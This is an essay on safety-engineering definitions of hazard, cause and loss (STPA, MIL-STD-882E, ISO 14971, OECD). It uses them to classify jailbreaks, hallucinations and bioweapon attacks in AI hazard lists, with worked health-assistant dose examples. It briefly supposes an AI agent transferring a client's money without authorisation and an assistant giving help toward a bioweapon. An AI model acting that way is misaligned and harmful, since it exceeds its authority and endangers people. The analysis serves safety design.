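# Causes, failure modes and losses mislabeled as hazards in AI hazard lists

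## What safety engineers mean by a hazard, a cause and a loss

Safety engineers work out how a system could do harm and change it to prevent that harm. One of their basic documents is the hazard list, a short list of the conditions that designers must keep the system out of. A loss is the harm itself, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. A cause is whatever brings the system into that state, such as a broken part, a design flaw, a human action or an attack. Hazard lists for artificial intelligence can include a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), a "hallucination" (an invented statement that a model presents as fact) and a "bioweapon attack". Whether all of these are hazards depends on how the word is defined.

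One careful use of the word "hazard" comes from System Safety, a discipline that American aerospace engineers founded in the 1950s to cope with complex military aircraft and ballistic missiles (Leveson, 2011, *Engineering a Safer World*). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on that tradition to create a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Its manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Engineers in aviation, defence and car-making use the method widely, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). Other bodies define "hazard" differently, but the Handbook's terms are precise enough for sorting the entries in a hazard list.

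### Losses, boundaries and the wind

An STPA analysis begins with losses. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, pollution, leaked data, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. The analyst identifies the stakeholders and what they value, then turns each value into a loss. For example, "human life" becomes "loss of life or injury to people". Some industries call losses accidents, mishaps or adverse events. A loss should not name a component or a cause, so "injury to passengers through brake failure" should be just "injury to passengers".

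Next, the analyst decides what the system is. Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together towards some goal. They stress that the analyst chooses its boundary, which need not be a physical one, and they recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. The environment is whatever lies outside the boundary and can still affect what happens.

A nuclear power plant shows how safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a loss. For people to die of radiation, the plant has to release radioactive material, a town has to lie within reach, and the wind has to blow towards it. The plant's engineers can control whether it releases the material, but they cannot control the wind and may have had no say in where the town stands. The release is therefore the hazard, the wind and the town are part of the environment, and the deaths are the loss.

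Leveson puts the relation in one line:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

A hazard is a system state, or set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in a particular worst-case environment. A system's state is its relevant properties at a given time. Because the definition assumes a worst-case environment, an analyst does not have to show that a loss is likely or that it happens every time. For example, if a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it out to sea, the hazard has occurred even though no loss has followed.

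Leveson uses a typical chemical plant to show why a hazard should be something the plant's designers can control, rather than the deaths that may result. The owners build the plant far from any town, but over the years people move closer for jobs or cheap land. A release that would once have drifted over empty fields now reaches houses, even though the plant hasn't changed. The designers can design against "uncontrolled release of chemicals", but listing "death of residents" as the hazard would make them responsible for zoning, evacuation plans and the weather as well.

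However, the boundary depends on who is doing the analysis. A local government controls land use around the plant, so it can draw a wider boundary and will find more hazards inside it. It makes little sense to ask whether something is a hazard before specifying the system under analysis and who controls it.

### Where causes come in

In STPA, analysts deliberately leave causes until late in the analysis. After listing the losses and hazards, they model who or what controls what, from managers and operators down to software and machinery. They then look for unsafe control actions, which occur when a controller omits a command that safety requires, gives one that creates a hazard, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues one for too long or stops it too soon. Finally, they ask why these unsafe actions might occur.

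Leveson and Thomas work through the example of an airliner's automatic brakes. The aircraft has landed, but the brake controller does not brake because it has received no touchdown signal. The wheels may be skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly to register, a filter may be delaying the speed reading, a sensor may have failed, or an adversary may be feeding the controller false data. These are all causes of one hazard, an aircraft that slows down too little after landing. The adversary's false data is included because STPA handles deliberate and accidental causes alike.

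The wet runway is outside the designers' control, but it helps cause the hazard. The environment can therefore contribute to a hazard as well as turn one into a loss.

### What an entry has to satisfy

The Handbook sets three criteria, and an entry must meet all of them to count as a system-level hazard:

- It describes a state or condition of the system. "Hydraulic leak" does not qualify, because it is a cause inside one component, and neither does "strong wind", which belongs to the environment.
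- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- It describes something to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" is a system state, and a flying aircraft can certainly crash, but an airline whose aircraft never fly has no purpose.

This definition requires a hazard to be preventable, while a common looser one counts anything with the potential to do harm. Leveson objects that nearly every state of a working system has that potential, so the looser definition doesn't help designers decide what to prevent. In air traffic control, she says, two planes in the air are a hazard only if they are closer together than the minimum separation.

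Leveson and Thomas offer a template for wording a hazard, which gives the system, the unsafe condition, and a link to the losses that may follow. For example, "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" gives the system and the unsafe condition, and is linked to loss of life, damage to the aircraft, a failed mission and unhappy customers.

The link between a hazard and a loss determines what belongs on the list. The Handbook's sample list for a nuclear plant includes "reactor shut down" as a hazard, even though shutting the reactor down is what one would want in a radiation emergency. It is on the list only because the stakeholders in that example also count lost electricity as a loss. If they didn't, it would not belong there.

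An analyst can also turn a well-formed hazard into a requirement, which the Handbook calls a constraint, almost mechanically by inverting the condition. The hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes the constraint "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation." A second kind of constraint applies when prevention fails. If aircraft do violate the minimum, something must detect the violation and keep them from colliding. Neither kind should prescribe a device, such as a collision avoidance system, because choosing one this early can rule out better solutions.

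Inverting hazards into requirements can expose conflicts while they are still easy to fix. The hazards that Leveson's 2011 book lists for automatic train doors include the doors opening when the train is not properly aligned with a platform, and passengers being unable to open them for an emergency evacuation between stations. Inverting the first gives a requirement that the doors open only at platforms, which conflicts with the requirement from the second that they open anywhere. The designers have to reconcile the two, for instance by making an exception for emergencies once the train has stopped.

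### Mistakes the Handbook warns about

Leveson and Thomas say a common error is to list a cause as a hazard. Their examples are "brake failure", "engine failure", "hydraulic leak" and "operator is distracted". They suggest a quick check of whether the entry refers to an individual component, such as the brakes or the hydraulic lines. If it does, it is not yet a system-level hazard. The entry should describe a condition of the whole system without specifying how it arose, because technical faults, bad requirements and human mistakes may all lead to the same condition.

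Engineers trained in older methods tend to make a related mistake. Many of those methods start with a list of component failures or departures from specified function, and the engineers then write their hazard lists the same way. Such a list may omit "controlled flight of aircraft into terrain", which can happen even when nothing on board has broken.

A hazard's wording can also be circular. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is uninformative because the hazard list is where the analyst defines what "unsafe" means for this system. The Handbook bars "unintended" and "accidental" for the same reason. The analyst should instead write the condition behind such a word, for example that the aircraft is out of control or too close to another aircraft.

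Leveson and Thomas's last warning is against long hazard lists. Their rule of thumb is that more than about seven to ten entries usually means the list has become too detailed too early, and a long list makes it harder to see what is missing. They advise merging entries and splitting them again later if the analysis needs it. For example, their entry "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" splits into ten sub-hazards about deceleration, acceleration and steering.

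Published examples do not always follow these rules. The Handbook's sample list of hazards for military aviation includes "collateral damage or friendly fire", which reads much more like a loss. In her 2011 book, Leveson analyses a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-shield tiles, and she lists damage to the robot among the accidents and again, in almost the same words, among the hazards. Leveson also says that no set of hazards is right or wrong, only one that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. That leaves room for choice about which hazards to include, but it does not explain how the same event can be both a hazard and the loss that the hazard leads to.

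### Failures and hazards are different sets

Confusing hazards with failures is probably the most entrenched of these mistakes, because much of safety engineering developed around parts that break. Leveson defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. Many failures endanger nobody. In *What is System Safety?*, the opening chapter of a draft textbook, Ladkin (2017) gives the example of a fuel injection fault that leaves a car's engine with less power than it should have, which is generally not dangerous. Engineers also design some systems so that certain failures leave them in a safe state. Old railway signals used a weight so that the arm dropped to STOP if the control cable snapped.

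A hazard can also arise when every part is working properly. Ladkin's example is a car travelling too fast for the conditions. Its engine, brakes and steering may all be working as specified. If the driver then brakes too late and hits the car in front, Leveson would not say the brakes failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

The Mars Polar Lander is the standard example from spaceflight. As the craft descended towards Mars, it deployed its landing legs, which set off its sensitive touchdown sensors. Engineers knew that deployment would produce these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated the signal as a landing and, as specified, shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The craft hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, points out that every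 component performed exactly as designed. A list of component failures would therefore not have included this accident, but the hazard "engines shut down while the craft is above the surface" would have covered it, whatever the reason for the shutdown.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands followed a similar pattern. During a restart, an unexpected reaction produced gas in a reactor. An automatic protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle until the reactor burst. Leveson writes in her 2026 paper that the protection devices worked as designed, but the design was flawed.

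She goes further and argues that software hardly ever fails in the engineering sense. It does what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. This describes a brake controller or a lander better than a language model, whose developers train it rather than write its answers line by line. When a model invents a number, no part of the software has broken, but the answer is not what the developers wanted. It is reasonable to call that a failure mode, meaning a way a component departs from its intended function. Whether a hazard results depends on what the number is and where it is used.

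### A wrong dose

Suppose a company runs a health-information assistant. The system consists of a language model, a reference database the model searches, a filter that screens the answers, the interface and the staff who operate the system. A user asks how much of a painkiller she can safely take in a day. The model generates a made-up figure far above the real maximum, and the filter doesn't block it. The assistant presents the figure as a safe dose. She takes that amount without asking a pharmacist, and it injures her.

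| What happens | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a figure | Cause | It happens inside one component and can bring the hazard about |
| The assistant presents an excessive medicine dose to a user as safe | Hazard | It is a condition of the whole system that the designers can and must prevent |
| The user takes the dose unchecked | Environment | It lies outside the boundary and decides whether harm follows |
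| The user is injured | Loss | It is the outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable |

The filter's miss is also a cause. Like "aircraft in flight", "the assistant answers questions about medicines" would not qualify as a hazard, because it describes what the system was built to do. Inverting the actual hazard gives the constraint that the assistant must not present an excessive dose as safe. A second constraint is that if it does, the operators must detect the error and warn the user.

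The cause and the hazard in this chain can each occur without the other. If the filter catches the invented figure, the cause has occurred but the hazard has not. The same is true if the model invents something harmless, such as the year the painkiller came on the market. The assistant can also present an excessive dose when the model has invented nothing. The database may hold an outdated leaflet that the model quotes accurately, or someone may have planted a false page in it. The model may even quote the correct adult maximum to a user whose kidney disease makes that amount dangerous, because nobody designed the interface to ask about kidney disease. In that last case, every component has worked as designed, as on the Mars lander.

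That case also shows that "excessive" describes a relation between the answer and the person who receives it. Leveson's definition allows such relations. For example, an aircraft flying too close to a mountain is a hazard, although the mountain is part of the environment. Similarly, the first hazard in the Handbook's sample list for radiation therapy is a dose that is wrong in amount, location or timing. The entry doesn't specify whether a machine, a program or a tired technician caused the error. If the user of the health assistant shows the figure to a pharmacist, who tells her not to take that dose, the hazard has still occurred even though nobody is hurt.

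## Three definitions of hazard, and how each classifies jailbreaks, hallucinations and bioweapon attacks

Some other safety bodies would call the painkiller itself the hazard, because it can injure the user. Others would say a hazard occurred only when the pharmacist stepped in, because harm was then plausible but did not happen. Definitions vary even within one industry. The IADC Lexicon, from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, lists several in its *Hazard* entry. One defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of an agent, another as an object or condition that could do harm, and another as a situation or event.

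Most definitions of "hazard" relevant to AI describe it as one of three things: a condition of the system, a source of harm, or an event that could lead to harm.

### A condition of the system

Like STPA, the US Department of Defense treats a hazard as a system condition. Its standard for defence projects, *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, or damages equipment, property or the environment. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. The standard therefore separates causes, hazards and losses much as Leveson does. Contractors must also keep a log that lists hazards, their associated mishaps and the measures against them as separate items.

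The military definition is looser than STPA's in that it only requires a condition that "could" lead to a mishap. The condition need not describe the whole system or be something the designers can prevent. "Brake failure", which Leveson and Thomas would remove from a hazard list, is arguably such a condition, although it also fits the military's description of a causal factor.

In another respect the military wording is narrower, because a mishap has to be unintentional. That limit makes sense for a department whose products are often meant to kill, but it excludes harm that someone deliberately uses a system to cause. STPA has no such limit. Slides on the method from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, include both intentional and inadvertent losses and define "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way.

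### A source of harm

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is joint guidance from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards. It defines a hazard differently, as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The source can be a substance, a form of energy or a sharp edge, and it is a hazard even when nothing has gone wrong. The guide states that all products and systems include hazards.

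The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/TR 24971* (2020), India's edition of ISO guidance on medical devices, gives sharp edges as an example of a hazard and notes that a scalpel's blade is sharp on purpose. An STPA analyst, by contrast, would leave "scalpel is sharp" off the hazard list for the same reason as "aircraft in flight". Surgeons need a sharp blade, so designers cannot aim to prevent the sharpness.

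ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known to engineers as ISO 14971, distinguishes a hazard from a "hazardous situation". A hazard is a source of harm, such as a bottle of acid, even if it is locked in a cupboard and harming nobody. In a hazardous situation, people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard. A sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation, which can then lead to harm.

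In one of ISO's examples, a hospital reuses anaesthesia tubing, and the hazard is microbial contamination. The sequence of events is that the manufacturer supplies poor instructions for decontaminating the tubing and staff then use a contaminated tube on a patient. The hazardous situation is the release of bacteria into the patient's airway, and the harm is an infection. ISO lets the manufacturer calculate the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm.

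STPA's "hazard" is close to ISO's "hazardous situation", but not identical. When the chemical plant's toxic cloud drifts out to sea, an STPA analyst records a hazard. An ISO analyst would call the chemical the hazard and the release a "hazardous event", which ISO/IEC define as an event that can cause harm. The ISO analyst would record a hazardous situation only if the cloud reached something it could damage.

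AI systems mostly produce information, and practitioners disagree about whether information can be a hazard in this sense. ISO's list of example hazards includes diagnostic information, such as examination results and image artefacts, alongside voltage, viruses and falling objects. In another ISO example, a user doesn't notice a device's measurement error, and the clinician receives incorrect information and misdiagnoses the patient, whose disease gets worse. The Johner Institute objects in *Hazard and hazardous situation*, its guide for device makers, that incorrect information cannot directly harm anyone. In its view, such information is one of a series of causes that can lead to a hazard, and many companies have adopted narrower definitions for this reason.

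ERA's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces a note from ISO's workplace safety standard saying that hazards can include hazardous situations, which ISO 14971 keeps separate. "Source of harm" is broad enough that two careful analysts can both follow ISO and still disagree about whether an entry is a hazard.

ISO's general risk vocabulary offers a way to tighten the definition of a hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the vocabulary treats hazards as one type of "risk source". A hazard has a property, condition or state that can itself cause harm, such as high voltage. Poor data quality and unclear decision-making authority are risk sources but not hazards, because they can give rise to risk but are not harmful in themselves.

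### An event that could lead to harm

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition written specifically for AI, which was meant to let governments report AI incidents in a common format. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that it "could plausibly lead" to an incident.

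Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, and their notes say that "use" includes intentional misuse. They also say that hazards can lie in a system's design, training or operating context. A malfunction, a misuse and an unsafe condition can therefore all be AI hazards. The OECD separates potential harm from actual harm but does not distinguish causes from states.

This changes how an analyst labels the same answer when the outcome differs. If the health assistant presents an excessive dose as safe and a pharmacist intervenes, the OECD would record a hazard. If the user takes the dose and it injures her, the OECD would record an incident. In STPA the hazard is the same in both cases, and the second case adds a loss. The OECD's choice suits its purpose because someone who reports an event to a public monitor usually knows whether anybody got hurt, but may not know which component failed.

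Event-based definitions of "hazard" are older than AI policy. According to a glossary hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, the Council of Europe applies the word to dangerous events and circumstances, whether or not an emergency follows.

### Sorting the three entries

The table applies each family to the three entries. Several answers depend on context, because the entries are only one or two words long.

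| Entry | Condition of the system (STPA, MIL-STD-882E) | Source of harm (Guide 51, ISO 14971) | Event or circumstance (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | **Cause.** It gets the model past its rules, but a filter may still block the answer. | **Usually an event in the sequence.** ISO puts exploitable software vulnerabilities among the events and circumstances that can produce a hazardous situation. | **Hazard**, if the misuse could plausibly lead to harm. |
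| Hallucination | **Cause.** It occurs inside one component and may be harmless. Under the looser military wording, a lasting tendency to invent doses might count as a hazard. | **Disputed.** ISO's examples include incorrect information as a hazard, but some practitioners call it a link in the causal chain. | **Hazard**, if it could plausibly lead to harm. **Incident**, if it has done so. |
| Bioweapon attack | **Event in the environment that brings about a loss.** The military definition of a mishap excludes it, because the harm is deliberate. | **Hazardous event.** The pathogen is the hazard and the illness is the harm. | **Incident**, if it harms people and an AI system contributed. **Hazard**, if it fails or someone stops it. |

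People use "jailbreak" for the prompt, for the act of sending it, and for the weakness that makes it work. None of these is a condition of the whole system, so none is an STPA hazard. A "jailbroken" model, one that now follows requests its rules forbid, comes closest, but that is a state of only one component. The STPA hazard occurs when the system as a whole delivers something dangerous, such as working instructions for a nerve agent to a member of the public. This can also happen without a jailbreak, for example because the developer never trained the model to refuse that request or a customer switched off the filter.

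A company that follows ISO standards has to analyse jailbreaks even if it does not label them hazards. Guide 51 requires standards writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance includes intentional acts in that category.

### The same invented dose in a novel

"Hallucination" also has two meanings, a particular false answer and a model's general tendency to give false answers. Ziosi and colleagues use the second when describing how regulatory frameworks classify risk sources. They cite hallucination as an example of a model "propensity", which such frameworks list separately from capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks.

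Suppose a novelist asks a story-writing tool for a scene in which a doctor prescribes the correct dose of a painkiller, and the model invents a figure far above the real maximum, as it did for the user of the health assistant. The component has departed from its intended function in the same way. But nobody's treatment depends on the dialogue in a novel, while the health assistant presents the figure as advice to someone deciding how many tablets to take. The danger comes from how the system presents the figure and what the recipient is likely to do with it.

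All three definitions allow for this difference. In STPA, the hazard is absent because the story tool has not presented an excessive dose to a patient as safe. Under ISO 14971, there is no hazardous situation because the false figure has not exposed anybody to harm. Under the OECD definition, the scene is not a hazard because it could not plausibly lead to an incident.

An STPA critic might reply that the definition assumes a worst-case environment, in which a reader copies the fictional doctor. By that argument, every false sentence in every novel would be a hazard. But a hazard must be something to prevent, and a story tool that could never write a false sentence would have no purpose. The argument is much stronger if users regularly ask the tool for medical advice. The designers would then have good reason to add a hazard about dosing advice to the tool's list.

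### What a developer controls in an attack

Even with a chatbot's help, someone who wants to carry out a biological attack needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill, a way to spread the pathogen and a target, and must avoid being caught first. These conditions play the same role as the wind and the town near the nuclear plant, and an AI developer controls none of them.

The developer has some control over whether its system helps with a bioweapon attack, so a suitable STPA hazard would be "the system gives an unauthorised user substantial help in making a biological weapon". The developer can try to prevent this through training, filters and limits on access. If prevention fails, its staff can still detect the conversation, close the account and warn the authorities. The attack itself happens outside the system boundary, but the resulting deaths still count as a loss. According to a passage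 of the STPA Handbook quoted by Eclipse, a software foundation, losses may involve aspects of the environment that the designers control only partly or not at all.

The hazard occurs even if the user is a curious student with no laboratory, because STPA assumes a worst-case environment. That assumption is useful for deciding what to prevent, but it does not show how large the risk is. To estimate the risk, an analyst has to ask how many capable attackers there are and what else could stop them. Ziosi and colleagues criticise the capability thresholds that many AI developers set, which are levels of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards, because they often neglect external factors such as the threat landscape.

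### Which labels are actually wrong

Calling a jailbreak or a hallucination a hazard is clearly wrong only under STPA's strict version of the state-based definition. Under the military version, a jailbreak is better described as a causal factor, and the classification of "hallucination" depends on whether the word means one answer or a lasting tendency. Under the ISO definition, both are debatable. Under the OECD definition, both can be hazards if the context makes harm plausible. A safety engineer who tells the keeper of an OECD-style incident database that "a jailbreak isn't a hazard" is applying the wrong definition.

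Of the three terms, "bioweapon attack" comes closest to failing every definition of hazard. If it means an attack that has killed people, no family of definitions counts it as a hazard. In STPA, the attack is part of the environment and the deaths are losses. ISO would call it a hazardous event that has led to harm, and the OECD would call it an incident if an AI system contributed to it. The Department of Defense has no category for it.

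There are two ways to defend listing "bioweapon attack" as a hazard. The label could mean an attack that has not succeeded, such as a plot that police break up, which the OECD would accept as a hazard. It could also be shorthand for whatever in an AI system might contribute to an attack. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, allows people to name a hazard after the harm they expect from it, as in "drowning hazard" or "electric shock hazard".

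The shorthand is less informative for AI than for water. A "drowning hazard" sign usually stands next to a pond, so everyone can see what needs a fence. The label "bioweapon attack" on an AI list doesn't identify the source, which could be the model's knowledge of virology, a missing filter, or a link to software that orders DNA. The label is defensible if the entry also identifies the source, but designers can't tell from the label alone what to change.

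Each of the three labels is therefore correct under at least one reading of at least one definition. The definitions still limit what an author can call a hazard, because every family of definitions distinguishes harm from what comes before it. So "hallucination" and "patient injured" cannot both be hazards on the same list, whichever definition its author uses.

### One team's hazard is another team's cause

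A more serious objection is that an entry's type depends on the analyst. ISO accepts this and tells manufacturers to decide what to call a hazard "to suit the particular analysis", and it says the same about hazardous situations. If someone leaves the cover off a high-voltage terminal, one analyst may call the missing cover a hazardous situation, while another may use the term only once a person touches the terminal. Oil and gas engineers have a similar problem later in the causal chain. A note in the IADC Lexicon's *Hazardous Event* entry says that hazardous events can also be consequences.

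The invented dose can also change type depending on the system boundary. The developer that sells access to the model might draw its boundary around the model and its own filters. An invented dose that gets past the filters has left that system, so "the service returns an excessive dose as fact" could be a hazard on the developer's list. For the company behind the health assistant, which buys the model as one of several components, the same output is a cause. A hospital that gives the assistant to its nurses might draw a wider boundary. Its hazard would be "a patient receives an excessive dose", and the assistant's answer would be one of the causes.

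Such boundaries are especially hard to draw for AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that some companies both build models and provide services based on them, while others adapt existing models for new industries. They find little guidance on where to draw the boundary when a system combines parts from several vendors. There is also no standard way to list what each part depends on or who is responsible where the parts connect.

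The objection shows that types are relative to the system boundary, but not that they are arbitrary. Once the hospital has drawn its boundary, it can say whether an invented dose is a cause or a hazard. Wherever the boundary is drawn, the invented dose comes before the injury, and the injury is a loss for the developer, the health company and the hospital.

Whoever writes a hazard list therefore has to state its boundary and level of analysis and keep to them. An organisation that works at several levels can keep a list for each, so that a hazard on the developer's list becomes a cause on the hospital's. It should not include both "the model invents a dose" and "a patient receives an excessive dose" as hazards in the same list, because no single boundary makes both of them hazards in the STPA sense.

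A developer could abuse this freedom by drawing the boundary around the bare model and disclaiming responsibility for everything users do with it. Leveson and Thomas's advice to include the parts that designers have some control over counts against this, as does the ISO/IEC rule on foreseeable misuse. Declaring the boundary also helps, because regulators and customers can then see what the developer has left out and dispute it.

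A hazard label should be judged against the definition and boundary that its list declares. Listing "jailbreak" as a hazard is an error if the list claims to follow STPA, but may be correct if it follows the OECD's definition. If a list declares no definition, a reader can still check whether all its entries play the same role. A list that puts causes, unsafe states and losses in one column fails that check under any of these definitions, because even the OECD's, the most permissive, separates actual harm from potential harm.

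## What a wrong label does to the analysis

A list that mixes causes, hazards and losses may still name only real dangers, so it is fair to ask what harm the mixing does. The argument against mixing them is based on STPA's strict definition of a hazard, not on measurements, and the figures in the medicine example below are invented.

The quickest way to find a wrong label is to invert the entry into a constraint. The analyst then asks who would have to obey it and whether the danger would be gone if they did.

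| Entry | Inverted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The model must resist every jailbreak. | Developers can work towards this, but the system may still give dangerous help to someone who simply asks for it. |
| Hallucination | The model must never invent anything. | This forbids harmless inventions and allows a dangerous dose copied from an old leaflet. |
| Bioweapon attack | No bioweapon attack shall occur. | Every government, laboratory and would-be attacker in the world would have to comply. |
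| The assistant gives operational help towards a bioweapon attack | The assistant shall not give operational help towards a bioweapon attack. | Developers can design for this and look for breaches of it. |

### A cause in place of the hazard

Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013) gives the example of a chemical reactor with a reflux condenser, which cools vapour and returns it to the vessel as liquid. If the hazard list mentions the condenser, engineers may only look for ways to improve it. Listing the hazard as the reactor getting too hot means they can also consider controlling the temperature without a condenser.

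Leveson and Thomas tell a similar story about a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Its rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals in the real aircraft did not. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software didn't show the dip, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Anyone who took "pedal breaks" as the problem could have fitted stronger pedals or retrained the pilots and left the software fault in place.

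Listing "jailbreak" as a hazard likewise narrows the search to trick prompts. A developer could make the model immune to every known jailbreak and still not know how often the system gives dangerous instructions.

Lists of causes for AI systems also go out of date quickly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Many applications also depend on a model from another company, which may update it without notice. After such an update, the health assistant may produce excessive doses for reasons nobody had listed. "The assistant presents an excessive dose as safe" would still be the right hazard, because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

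### A failure mode in place of the hazard

Inverting "hallucination" into a safety requirement gives "the model must not hallucinate", which is both too strict and too weak. Counting hallucinations to measure danger has the same two faults. The count includes every invented book title and wrong birthday, even harmless ones, and omits recommendations of excessive doses that have other causes. It may therefore fall while the number of dangerous answers rises.

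### A loss in place of the hazard

An AI developer can't enforce the rule "no bioweapon attack shall occur", and it can't learn much from whether the rule holds. A year without an attack is weak evidence that the assistant refuses to help, since attacks are rare anyway. An attack by someone who had never used the assistant would break the rule without revealing any fault in the system. The developer can, however, test whether the assistant gives operational help by sending it requests and reading the answers.

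*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, defines a hazard log as a list of potential harms, such as unsafe content and privacy violations. It also asks for the probability that each hazard occurs given a particular input. A tester can estimate that probability for unsafe content by sending the same input many times. But if "privacy violation" means the harm a person suffers after the system reveals her address, the probability also depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. The proposal acknowledges that nobody can judge impact without knowing the setting where people use the system.

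Confusing causes with losses can also make a simple question look deep. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss goal misspecification, which means giving an AI system an objective that differs from what its designers want. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars of damage, or once people can foresee a certain number of deaths. Listing causes, hazards and losses separately mostly answers the question. A misspecified goal is a cause however large the damage is, and the dollars and deaths measure the loss. The missing entry is the hazard between them, such as "the agent transfers a client's money without authorisation".

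### Eighty excessive doses

Suppose that in a million conversations, the health assistant presents an excessive dose as safe 80 times. The model fabricated the figure in 40 of these cases. An outdated source document contributed to 30, and an error in converting units contributed to 20. In 10 cases both the document and the conversion were wrong, so the total is:

40 + 30 + 20 − 10 = 80

The table shows what each repair would achieve, assuming that either fault alone would have made the dose excessive in each of those 10 cases.

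| Repair | Excessive doses prevented | Excessive doses left |
|---|---|---|
| End fabrication | 40 | 40 |
| Replace outdated documents | 20 | 60 |
| Correct the unit conversion | 10 | 70 |
| Replace the documents and correct the conversion | 40 | 40 |

Eliminating fabrication completely would solve only half the problem. Replacing the documents and correcting the conversion would together solve just as much, although each repair looks far less useful when judged separately. Updating a database and fixing some arithmetic would probably also take less work than stopping a language model from ever making things up.

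For this kind of comparison, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined the "risk reduction worth" of a nuclear plant feature, or how much it matters for reducing the risk further. They also measured how much a feature matters for keeping the risk at its present level. The second measure is the right one for the assistant's filter, because the fabricated doses that the filter already blocks are not among the 80. A team that looked only at the 80 might conclude that it could remove the filter.

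The overlap between causes can also point to a common origin. Engineers often analyse a hazard with a fault tree, a diagram that works down from one unwanted event to the combinations of causes that can produce it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, warn that these combinations are not normally independent, because the same basic event may belong to several of them. If the document fault and the conversion fault occurred independently at 30 and 20 per million conversations, they would coincide about once in 1.7 billion. Ten coincidences per million suggest a common origin, perhaps that the old leaflets give doses in teaspoons, which the software converts badly.

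A flat risk register, an organisation's list of the risks it tracks, would hide all this. If it had separate rows for fabrication (40), outdated documents (30), unit errors (20) and excessive doses (80), the rows would add up to 170. That is more than twice the number of excessive doses, because the sum counts every excessive dose once as a hazard and at least once more through its causes.

Suppose the model fabricates something 5,000 times in the same million conversations. Of those fabrications, 40, or 0.8%, end in an excessive dose that the assistant presents as safe. The rest include harmless errors and figures that the filter caught. Some may contribute to other hazards, such as telling a user with chest pain to wait until morning, but we can't tell how many from the total.

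### Setting priorities and choosing tests

A manager who ranks the register by frequency will put fabrication first, with 5,000 cases, and the unit error last. Fabrication may deserve first place because it is the largest single contributor to the hazard, but its frequency is a poor reason to put it there. The total number of cases is also a poor target, because a team could cut fabrication by 99%, to 50 cases, without removing any of the 40 dangerous ones, or remove all 40 and barely change the total.

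Suppose the second team checks every dose against an up-to-date reference table before the user sees it. If the check works, it catches fabricated figures, outdated figures and conversion errors, because it runs after all three would have occurred. Someone who lists "hallucination" as the hazard is less likely to think of this check than someone who lists "excessive dose".

Ziosi and colleagues see a related weakness in capability thresholds. When developers use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk, they no longer tie safeguards to concrete accident or harm scenarios, which makes the safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

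The label also affects testing. An entry called "hallucination" encourages testers to measure factual accuracy, perhaps by asking the model alone thousands of general-knowledge questions. That test could miss every fault outside the model. If the entry were "excessive dose presented as safe", testers would run the whole assistant, including its database and filter. They would plant outdated leaflets, mix units, describe users with kidney disease, and compare each answer with the safe maximum for that user.

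### Arguing safety hazard by hazard

Wrong labels can do the most damage in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe a common form in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. The main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is supported by a claim for each hazard that the developers have dealt with it, and each of those claims is supported by evidence. The argument assumes that the developers have identified all the hazards correctly. Hawkins and colleagues warn that omitting a hazard, or defining one inadequately, might invalidate the safety claim.

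Suppose the health assistant's safety case claims that the developers have eliminated fabrication, and the evidence for this is perfect. The assistant would still present 40 excessive doses per million conversations, yet the case would look complete. If the claim were about excessive doses instead, a reviewer who saw only evidence about fabrication would have an obvious reason to ask about the database and the unit conversion.

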